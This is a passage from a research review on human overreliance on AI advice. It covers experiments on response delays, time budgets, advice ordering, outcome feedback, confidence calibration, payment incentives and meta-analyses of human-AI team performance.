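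With chatbots, a delay can have the opposite effect. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) summarizes an experiment from *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), in which people waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for an answer to begin. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than the others did. The researchers had set the delays, so a longer wait did not indicate a better answer. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* warns that people who equate slowness with quality may trust slow systems too much.

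Chen and colleagues studied real use on a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Across 324,029 conversations, answers that took longer because of congestion did not win more votes. But each doubling of the wait made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. These studies measured ratings, votes and continued use, so they don't show whether waiting helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

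### Giving people time to move away from the AI's answer

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, studied people who could see the advice from the start. They treat the AI's answer as an anchor and describe its pull with a formula:

odds of an answer = (evidence from the case)^α × (evidence from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

For an ideal reasoner, all three exponents are 1. Anchoring means that β is greater than 1, so the person gives the AI's answer too much weight. Suppose someone thinks a student's record makes failing three times as likely as passing, but an AI that is right 70% of the time predicts a pass. If the prior odds are even, the odds of a pass are 1/3 × 7/3, or about 0.8, and the person should predict a fail. If β is 1.5, the AI's prediction multiplies the odds by about 3.6 instead of 2.3. The odds of a pass rise to about 1.2, and the person follows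 the AI.

The formula treats the AI's answer and the person's own reading as independent evidence. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study made mistakes by assuming this about X-rays, so a β of 1 isn't always the right weight either.

Rastogi and colleagues suggest that people start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it, but stop at the first plausible alternative because adjusting takes effort. If so, more time should let them adjust further. To test this, the researchers asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, using ten facts such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases, participants judged 36 more while seeing the AI's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and couldn't move on early.

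The researchers reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions to create mistakes that participants could be expected to catch. People rejected 48% of these when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected about 10% of the predictions on the other 28 cases, however long they had. So the extra time doesn't seem to have made people warier of the AI's advice in general.

But the AI also made its own mistakes on seven of those 28 cases, and extra time did not make people disagree with it more often there. Extra time helped with planted errors, where the student's record pointed the other way, but apparently not with the errors a real model makes. Rastogi and colleagues chose times ranging from barely enough to plenty, so the experiment may show that hurrying people does harm, rather than that waiting helps people who already have enough time.

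### More time when the AI is unsure

Nobody can spend longer on every case, and extra time on cases the AI gets right may tempt people away from good advice. Rastogi and colleagues therefore treat time as a budget. They assume that more time raises accuracy when the AI's confidence is low and reduces it when confidence is high. If so, the best plan is to give each high-confidence case the shortest acceptable time and share out the rest:

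time per low-confidence case = (average time − share of high-confidence cases × shortest time) / share of low-confidence cases

If cases average 17.5 seconds and half of them are high-confidence, giving those the minimum of 10 seconds leaves 25 seconds for each low-confidence case. Rastogi and colleagues used these figures in a second experiment, in which 479 people judged 40 students each. Confidence of 75% or more counted as high. The AI lacked three of the ten facts that participants could see, so people had something to add. On its own, the AI was right 60% of the time.

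| Group | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds per case | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Same time for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time based on confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time based on confidence, with the AI's confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The time rule alone made almost no difference. People who also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high" did significantly better on its low-confidence mistakes, though still much worse than people without AI. No group saw these labels without the time rule, so the labels alone may explain the improvement. Improving on the AI's ten low-confidence mistakes should have put the group with labels almost 2 points ahead of the constant-time group overall, but it was only 0.4 points ahead, so it probably lost most of the gain on other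 cases.

Part of the problem was that the AI's high-confidence predictions were right only 70% of the time, so six of its 16 mistakes were in the cases where the rule gave people the least time. More time might not have helped people correct many of these mistakes. People working alone for 25 seconds got only 30% of these six cases right, which suggests that the same students misled both them and the AI.

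Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the rule also made the AI look worse than it was, because people spent the longest on its least certain predictions. Those who weren't told why the times changed agreed with 84% of its high-confidence predictions, compared with 88% in the constant-time and random-time groups.

### What the time costs

If someone makes 200 decisions a day with an AI, adding 30 seconds to each takes 100 minutes, about a fifth of an eight-hour day. Adding 30 seconds only to the 10% of decisions where the AI is least certain takes 10 minutes.

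The table compares the two policies. It assumes that the AI is right on 60% of its 20 least certain cases. It also assumes that a delay makes people correct an extra 20% of the AI's mistakes and reject an extra 5% of its right answers, which is close to what cognitive forcing did in the meal experiment.

| | Delay on every case | Delay on the least certain tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Added time per day | 100 minutes | 10 minutes |
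| AI mistakes among the delayed cases | 20 | 8 |
| Extra mistakes corrected | 4 | 1.6 |
| Extra right answers rejected | 9 | 0.6 |
| Change in right decisions | −5 | +1 |

Delaying the advice on every case takes a fifth of the day and makes the decisions worse. Delaying it only on the 20 least certain cases improves them slightly, but does nothing about the other 12 mistakes, which the AI made with higher confidence. Any scheme that uses the AI's confidence to choose cases has this weakness, and overconfident scores make it worse. If the 20 least certain cases contained only three of the mistakes, even the selective delay would make the decisions slightly worse.

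### Advice for people in a hurry

In an emergency room, the time a tool takes may matter as much as its accuracy. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured both with a puzzle in which people prescribed medicine to sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine earned a full point, and a correct but inferior medicine earned half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

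Some people saw the AI's recommendation and explanation right away (AI-first), and others saw them only after giving their own answer (human-first). On each puzzle, a mixed group randomly got AI-first help, human-first help or no help. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between working with and without a timer, but those who had worked with one kept working fast after it was removed. In the second, 316 people therefore worked for 20 minutes each, either with timers throughout or with none. The timers suggested a limit of 60 seconds per puzzle but didn't enforce it.

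| | Score, no timers | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance | Score, timers | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 86 | – | 51% | 44 | – |
| AI-first | 77% | 76 | 41% | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Human-first | 79% | 79 | 36% | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Mixed | 73% | 76 | 50% | 73% | 54 | 44% |

Overreliance here includes accepting the AI's inferior recommendations as well as its wrong ones. Without timers, the three groups with AI help did not differ significantly on any measure. With timers, the AI-first group was 14 seconds faster than the human-first group and overrelied more, but its score was not significantly lower. Half of the AI's faulty recommendations still earned half a point, which limited how much following them lowered the score.

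The better order depends on whether patients are waiting. At these speeds, a participant in the AI-first group would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points, while one in the human-first group would treat about 22 and earn about 17. If every mistake were dangerous and nobody were waiting, the human-first group's lower overreliance might matter more.

Without timers, people in the mixed group overrelied on AI-first advice significantly more than people who got it on every puzzle. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect. A system that withholds advice on doubtful cases may therefore make people less critical of the advice it does show. The scarcity effect disappeared when people were timed.

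Swaroop and colleagues also looked at who benefited from answering before seeing the AI's advice. They split participants into those who overrelied more and those who overrelied less, a tendency that stayed fairly stable over the 20 minutes. On hard puzzles with timers, people in the mixed group who overrelied more scored 70% when they had to answer first and 55% when they saw the advice first. People who overrelied less did about equally well either way and were faster when they saw the advice first. This suggests requiring an initial answer only from people who overrely more, and only on hard cases. However, the finding comes from an exploratory analysis with only about two dozen people in each half of the mixed group.

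### Software that chooses the kind of help

A designer could write such rules by hand or let software learn them. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which action earns the most reward in each situation. "Offline" means the software learns from recorded decisions and doesn't experiment on people while they work.

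Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, given that person's health, goals and preferences. Before each choice, the system took account of five things:

- whether the participant's need for cognition was high or low
- which of four topics decided the question, such as safety or the person's goal
- whether the AI's recommendation was right, as a stand-in for its uncertainty
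- how well the participant had done on that topic so far
- how well the participant had done on three opening questions without help

These make 64 possible situations. In each, the system could give no help, show an explanation without a recommendation, show both, or show both only if the participant asked. Its reward was

reward = (1 − λ) × (right on this question) + λ × (right on a later question without help)

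The system optimized only for accuracy when λ was 0 and only for learning when λ was 1. The accuracy version also ignored future rewards, so it was in effect a table showing which kind of help had led to the most correct answers in each situation. The data came from 142 people who had each received randomly chosen help on 24 questions, which gave an average of about 13 decisions for each combination of situation and help.

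Buçinca and colleagues tested the results on 316 new people and then on another 964. In both experiments, people gave significantly more right answers with the accuracy version than when they were always shown a recommendation with an explanation. In the second, the accuracy version also beat random help and explanations alone. People with a high need for cognition got 75% right in the first experiment, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people alone. In the second, people with a low need for cognition got 77% right, compared with 73% for the AI.

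Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from the learning version than from the accuracy version, but not more than from constant recommendations. In the larger experiment, the learning version had no significant advantage for anyone.

The accuracy version succeeded by keeping wrong advice from people rather than by making them think harder. It usually showed the recommendation and explanation when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, it hid the advice or, for people with a low need for cognition, sometimes put it behind a button. In the original data, these people clicked the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so the button worked almost as well as hiding the advice.

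In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations without a recommendation than from full advice, but they also overrelied more. This doesn't fit well with the theory behind cognitive forcing, that people overrely because they think too little. When the AI was wrong, its explanation described a real advantage of the worse exercises, and people who thought about it may have found it convincing.

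The gains in accuracy depend on the software having data on whether each recommendation was right, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. With only two options, those data also reveal the right answer, so the software could score 100% without a human. The experiments therefore show how much people gain when a system hides bad advice perfectly. A real system would have to rely on a confidence score, and it would probably show the recommendation and explanation in full when a wrong recommendation had a high score.

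## Telling people whether the AI was right

No software can hide all of an AI's wrong answers, but people might learn to recognize the rest from outcome feedback, which gives the right answer after each decision. They can learn how often the AI is right overall, which kinds of case it gets wrong, and how their own accuracy compares with the AI's. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy is not enough, because someone who learns only that an AI is right 95% of the time has a reason to follow all its advice more, including the 5% that is wrong.

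### How many cases each lesson takes

Suppose a radiologist reads 20 scans a day with an AI that is right 95% of the time. Each scan is either normal or abnormal, and she learns which immediately after reading it. One scan in ten shows a metal implant, and on those scans the AI is right only 70% of the time.

| What she wants to know | Cases that help | Scans needed | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
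| Whether the AI is right 95% or 85% of the time | All scans | 100 | 5 |
| How accurate it is on implant scans, to within 10 points | Implant scans | 800 | 40 |
| Whether to overrule it on implant scans | Disagreements on implant scans | 1,500 | 75 |

People who are told whether the AI was right can quickly learn its overall accuracy. In 100 scans, an AI that is right 95% of the time makes about five mistakes and one that is right 85% of the time makes about 15, so people will seldom confuse the two.

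The same 100 scans include only ten with implants, and the AI gets about three of those wrong. That might make her suspicious, but seven right answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 93%. She needs about 80 implant scans to estimate the accuracy to within 10 points, and that is enough only if she already suspects implants. If she also checks the patient's age, the scanner and the part of the body, she will probably find some pattern by chance.

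Even if she knows the AI is weak on implant scans, she doesn't know whether to overrule it, because she may be weak on them too. Suppose she is right on 80% of them, the AI is right on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They then disagree on 38% of implant scans, and she is right in 63% of those disagreements. Only the disagreements show which of them is better. She needs about 56 of them for just a 50% chance of ruling out luck by the usual statistical standard. Collecting that many takes about 1,500 scans, including those without implants.

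No experiment on feedback has lasted that long. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to reinterpret misleading confidence scores in 50 rounds, but their task was far easier to learn.

### Learning which assistant to follow

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how reliable an assistant is overall, the quickest of these lessons. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot and answered those five again.

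The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows how often people switched to the chatbot's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
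|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

When people were told whether a chatbot had been right, they followed one with a good record more than one with a bad record. Without this feedback, the record made no significant difference, even when the chatbot had been wrong four times out of four. The third experiment is the best evidence for this because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, while the first two took place at different times.

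In the third experiment, the fifth piece of advice was always wrong. The researchers chose a question that each participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the chatbot argued for the other answer. Among people who had seen the chatbot proved right four times, 67% gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those who got no feedback. With about 50 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

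Feedback therefore protected people from a chatbot that was always wrong, but made them more likely to accept the first mistake of one that had always been right. They learned how reliable the chatbot was overall, but four questions on mixed subjects gave them no pattern of errors from which to learn which answers to trust. A hospital is much more likely to buy an AI that is usually right than one that is always wrong, and with such an AI this kind of learning increases overreliance. It may still be worthwhile, because people also accept more of the right advice.

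Other results fit the same reading. Some people in the third experiment saw only a one-line message naming the supposed right answer, instead of having a conversation. They followed this hint less often than people followed advice given in conversation, but feedback had a similar effect. When the source had a perfect record, 25% followed the hint, compared with 6% when it had always been wrong. In the first experiment, where the fifth piece of advice was right for about half the participants, people switched to the suggested answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong. The difference was not significant, and it gives no evidence that people could tell right advice from wrong. These were the questions on which people had been least sure, and their accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

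Knowing something about the question did help. Combining first and fifth conversations from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 50% confident in their own answer switched to right and wrong advice almost equally often, while people who were 90% confident switched to right advice about 17 percentage points more often than to wrong advice. But people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, and in these experiments 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

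People without feedback did sometimes notice errors. In the second experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with them on the first four questions, they accepted 83% of the answers from a chatbot that was always right and 53% from one that was always wrong. Yet on the fifth question they followed the two chatbots about equally. They seem to have rejected particular claims without concluding that the source was bad. Jones and colleagues suggest that people need an outside authority to confirm their suspicion before they conclude this, but didn't test the idea.

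People also relied heavily on the chatbot from the start. In the fourth experiment, when people disagreed with the chatbot on the first question, they switched to its answer 83% of the time, even though it had no track record yet. Feedback therefore had much more room to lower reliance than to raise it.

### Overreacting to one bad result

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that was right about 79% of the time, a more ordinary record than four wrong answers out of four. In two experiments, 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They gave a probability for each of 12 couples, then went through the couples again with the AI's prediction on the screen and could revise their answers. Some learned after each revision what the couple had decided. Some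 also saw an explanation of either which facts most influenced the AI's predictions in general or which influenced its prediction for that couple.

Ahn and colleagues measured what they call "trust" by the weight of advice, which is a measure of reliance. Feedback raised reliance by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. Explanations had smaller, inconsistent effects. Feedback had a weaker effect on accuracy. It reduced the error in people's final predictions by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, which was not significant.

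The AI was more accurate than most participants, so following it more should have helped them. To find out why it helped so little, Ahn and colleagues looked at extreme responses. If someone first says 40% and then sees the AI's prediction of 60%, a final answer of 80% overshoots the advice, and 30% moves away from it. Feedback raised the share of responses that overshot from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from 3% to 7%. The feedback group made more very good predictions and more very bad ones.

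Moving away from the advice did harm on average, but the case against overshooting is weaker than it looks. By Ahn and colleagues' own estimates, people's error kept falling until they had moved about twice as far as the advice suggested. The way they scored predictions may explain part of this. They used the distance from the outcome, which counts as 0% or 100%, and that measure rewards extreme answers. If a couple has a 70% chance of a second date, an honest "70%" misses by 42 points on average, while "100%" misses by only 30. (The participants' pay depended on a different formula, which did not reward exaggeration in this way.)

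Ahn and colleagues also found that, with feedback, people who relied heavily on the AI for one couple tended to rely on it more for the next. They conclude that trust generally grew over time, but this result is closer to persistence, since successive decisions can be linked without any growth. When following the AI had made a prediction worse, however, people relied on it less for the next couple, and their predictions for that couple were also less accurate. Neither pattern of reliance appeared without feedback.

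People who relied less on the AI after seeing it make a mistake mostly lost good advice, because one couple's unexpected decision is almost no evidence of whether the AI will be right about another couple. Someone who knew what kind of couple the AI misjudged could have been sceptical about those couples, but ten scored cases with about two errors among them were hardly enough to learn that. The pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a direct test.

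### Learning how far to trust oneself

Feedback can also correct people's views of their own accuracy. Imagine someone who says she is 90% sure of an answer but is right only 65% of the time when she feels that sure. An AI disagrees and gives its own answer a calibrated score of 75%. She keeps her answer because 90 is more than 75, but she would switch if feedback had shown her how often she is right.

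*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is one reason confidence displays have achieved so little. Designers have worked on the AI's confidence while assuming that people's own confidence is accurate. In a first study, participants predicted people's incomes, rated their confidence and then saw the AI's answer. The researchers called an answer mismatched if the person was confident and wrong, or unsure and right. Mismatches were associated with significantly more errors in using the AI's advice, though this alone doesn't show that the misplaced confidence caused the errors.

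Their second study left out the AI and compared three ways of correcting people's confidence:

- **Think the Opposite**, which makes people consider that their answer may be wrong
- **Thinking in Bets**, which makes them treat each answer as a bet
- **Calibration Status Feedback**, which tells them how well their confidence has matched their accuracy

Considering the opposite and getting feedback both brought people's confidence closer to their real accuracy, compared with no help. But people found considering the opposite more complex and mentally demanding, and they liked it less. Feedback worked about as well without these drawbacks, but it requires someone to know the right answers, whereas people can question their own judgment at any time.

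In the third study, people again received advice from the AI. Those the researchers had helped to correct their confidence made better decisions and rejected right advice less often than people who got no such help, but they did not follow wrong advice less often.

That one-sided result makes sense if most participants were overconfident. Correcting overconfidence gives people a reason to defer more often, which reduces underreliance but can't reduce overreliance. Only underconfident people would learn to keep their right answers when the AI disagrees. Ma and colleagues found that performance improved, so the extra deference was useful with their AI.

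Ma and colleagues distinguish their method from the tutorial in *Knowing About Knowing*, which tried to correct people's view of their overall ability at a task. A person can know that she is good at predicting incomes and still be unable to tell which of her predictions are likely to be wrong. She needs to be able to tell this to decide when to defer to the AI, and learning it takes more examples than learning her overall ability.

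### Payment and feedback together

People may ignore feedback because they have little incentive to be accurate. The experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Ahn and colleagues can't show the effect of paying for accuracy, because the first paid nobody for it and the second paid everybody. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) introduced payment and feedback together.

The researchers studied "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines take to make 100 parts. Many people answer 100 minutes, but the right answer is five. Participants could ask a chatbot built on GPT-4o for help with each puzzle. On a random half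 of the puzzles, the researchers had secretly instructed it to give the tempting wrong answer with a confident explanation.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were more confident than people without it (77% compared with 65%), although half of its answers were wrong.

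The drop from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm than the 80%, which overstates how many people the chatbot misled. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people already find tempting, so some participants would have given it without any advice. Agreeing with the chatbot also doesn't prove that someone didn't check its answer, because a person may check an explanation and find it convincing.

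A second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle, which lowered their accuracy whether the chatbot was right or wrong. The third, with 450 people, tested whether accuracy payments and feedback would help. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other group got no accuracy payments or feedback. The d′ and c figures below are calculated from the first two rows, which cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

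| | Neither | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| d′ | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| c | −1.00 | −0.81 |
| Puzzles solved, chatbot right | 69% | 81% |
| Puzzles solved, chatbot wrong | 31% | 46% |
| Puzzles solved, no chatbot | 42% | 64% |

With payment and feedback, people rejected twice as much wrong advice and followed slightly more right advice, so the combination helps no matter how often the AI is right. Few interventions have so clearly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

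The last row suggests how this happened. The chatbot was unavailable on one randomly chosen puzzle, where the group with payment and feedback did 22 points better. They had become better at solving the puzzles themselves, and someone who has worked out that the answer is five minutes can reject "100 minutes" without knowing anything about the chatbot. They still followed the chatbot's wrong answers more than half the time, and their accuracy was about the same with it (63%) as without it (64%).

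The design can't separate the effects of payment and feedback. Payment may have made people work harder, and feedback on one puzzle may have taught them to distrust easy answers to the next, since all seven have a tempting wrong answer. If feedback worked that way, it would help much less with cases that don't share such a pattern. Shaw and Nave attribute the improvement to payment and feedback together.

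### Payment without feedback

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, come closer to isolating the effect of payment, because they varied payment without varying feedback. They ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always reply that they didn't know. The researchers picked questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Stronger models answered most of them correctly, so the results show how people respond to bad advice, not how often they will get it.

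In the first two experiments, people without AI answered "I don't know" to 36% and 44% of the questions. Among people who could ask the AI, the figures were 6% and 3%. They didn't have to use it or give an answer.

In the other three experiments, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Under these rules, answering makes sense only if they have at least an even chance of being right.

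| "I don't know" replies | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 4 | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Payment made no significant difference in Study 2, where the researchers mentioned it only once and also asked people to rate their confidence after each answer, which may have encouraged guessing. In Study 3, they reminded people of the payment before every question and dropped the ratings. Payment then raised "I don't know" replies from 2% to 8% among people with AI. Without payment, access to the AI had lowered these replies by 30 percentage points, so payment reversed about a fifth of that drop. Results were similar in Study 4, where the AI's answer appeared automatically.

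Payment also made people ask for advice less. In Study 3 they asked for it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. Payment did not raise accuracy without AI in that study, so it seems to have worked mainly by keeping some people away from bad advice.

At the rates in Study 3, the paid participants with AI would still have lost about 6 cents per question, when they could have lost nothing by replying "I don't know" every time. A likely reason they answered anyway is that they were confident. In Study 2, average confidence was 38% among paid participants without AI and 74% among those with it, and someone who is 74% sure has no reason to decline, however much is at stake.

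These experiments can't show whether payment helps people tell right advice from wrong, because almost all the advice was wrong. With a good AI, the same reluctance to ask for advice might have lowered accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues' larger bonus for solving mazes did reduce overreliance on an AI that was usually right, but people could check its answer by tracing a path. People in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments couldn't work out the colour of a uniform they didn't remember. Their results suggest that when people have no way to check the advice, payment mostly makes them more cautious, though still not nearly cautious enough.

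### When the truth arrives late, selectively or never

In the feedback experiments, people learned the true outcome of every case within seconds. Jones and colleagues point out that such feedback is probably unusual outside the laboratory. Outcomes there often come late, depend on many things besides the advice, or never come.

Delayed feedback is a familiar problem in diagnosis. If it takes six months to discover a missed tumour, a radiologist who reads 20 scans a day will have read about 2,500 more before she learns of the mistake. By then she may not remember the scan or what the AI recommended. The hospital may also have updated the software, so she would be learning about an AI she no longer uses.

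In hiring, it can also be hard to tell why a recommended applicant failed in the job. The recommendation may have been wrong, or the person may have had a bad manager. An employer who blames the AI for every failure will learn to distrust good advice.

Selective outcomes are more dangerous because they can look like ordinary feedback. In an invented example, an AI advises a judge on bail for 1,000 defendants, and the judge always follows it:

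| AI's advice | Defendants | Would return to court if released | AI's mistakes | Can the judge see them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 800 | 720 | 80 | Yes |
| Detain | 200 | 120 | 120 | No |

The judge sees 80 mistakes among 800 released defendants and concludes that the AI is right 90% of the time. Its real accuracy is 80%, and most of its mistakes involve detained defendants who would have returned to court. More experience won't correct the judge's estimate, because the judge never finds out whether a detained defendant would have returned. Every mistake the judge does see is a released defendant who failed to return, so the feedback can only push the judge toward detaining more people. Employers, similarly, don't see how the applicants they reject would have performed.

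In medicine, the bias can go in the opposite direction. A patient whose scan looks suspicious has a biopsy, and the doctor soon learns whether the alarm was false. But if a patient with a clear scan later turns out to have cancer, another hospital may find it. A doctor who sees the false alarms and few of the missed cancers may learn to dismiss the AI's warnings.

Institutions can fill some of these gaps by checking cases that would otherwise have no known outcome. A hospital can ask experts to review a random sample of scans that everyone considered clear, and an employer can hire a few applicants the AI would have rejected. Courts have less freedom to experiment because they would have to release people they had reason to detain.

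Institutions can also pool what they learn. Twenty radiologists who together read 400 scans a day would collect 1,500 cases in about four days. Once the outcomes were known, the hospital could warn all of them that the AI is weak on implant scans. But the hospital could not tell from the pooled figures whether a particular radiologist reads those scans better than the AI does. Each radiologist would still need about 56 disagreements of her own with the AI to find that out.

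## Pooled results and head-to-head comparisons

A tool that works in one experiment may fail in another with different people, a different task or a better AI. Researchers can therefore pool many experiments in a meta-analysis, or test several tools on the same task.

### The average of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Few of the AI systems were chatbots or other generative models. About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, and people nearly always made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

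The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations. If people's scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone did better than the AI | +0.46 |
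| The same, where the AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, though the estimated gain may be too high because there are signs that journals favoured studies with large gains. But on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with an earlier study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it.

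A habit of keeping one's own answer could produce part of the same pattern. Suppose there are two possible answers, people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and people adopt the AI's answer in 34% of disagreements where it is right and 20% where it is wrong, as in Berger and colleagues' datasets. Someone who is right 81% of the time, with an AI that is right 73% of the time, ends up at 81.3%, slightly better than either alone. If the person is right 73% of the time and the AI 81%, the person ends up at 77.7%, 3.3 points below the AI. The person is equally good at telling right advice from wrong in both cases, but keeping one's own answer does more harm when the AI is more often right than the person. This habit can't explain a jump to 90%, however, so the people identifying birds must have been choosing well.

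Neither showing the AI's confidence nor showing explanations made a significant difference to the pooled results. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to study these features less. But this is a weak test of confidence displays, because the experiments that showed confidence also differed from those that didn't in their tasks, participants and AI systems. About 98% of the variation in the results came from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. The analysis also measured only overall performance, not how people treated right and wrong advice, and it did not examine delays, feedback or having people judge before seeing the AI's advice.

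### A later review of generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated this analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual experiments.

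This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This doesn't show that explanations helped people catch the AI's errors, because people can also gain by following an accurate AI more often. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. Results were also better when people and the AI did different parts of a task, an arrangement that most experiments on advice don't allow.

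The automated method could introduce its own mistakes. A second AI agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 83% of the decisions to include or exclude papers after a full reading. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes for the 30 papers it checked.

### Three ways to change a chatbot's advice

Head-to-head comparisons avoid the problem of comparing unlike experiments. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 online workers two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice came in one of four versions:

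- **Ordinary:** an answer with an explanation.
- **Disclaimer:** the same, with a reminder to verify the information.
- **Highlighting:** the same, with red or pink marking the words the model was least sure of.
- **Implicit answer:** the reasoning without the answer, which people had to work out for themselves.

Half the advice on the LSAT questions was wrong. The table covers cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer. Its last two columns are calculated from the first two.

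| Version | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance. People also seemed to follow right advice less often, but those drops were not significant. With highlighting, people rejected wrong advice 18 percentage points more often and right advice 14 points more often. Even if every extra rejection of wrong advice led to a right answer, highlighting would lower accuracy when the AI was right in more than about 56% of disagreements.

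Of the three changes Bo and colleagues tested, only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed, from 1.17 to 1.62. This could easily be chance, because they tested the ratio 12 times, counting the jar estimates, and only this result was significant. None of the three changes significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers on either task. Vicente and Matute's general warning reduced errors in one experiment but not in the next. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a disclaimer that appears on every answer.

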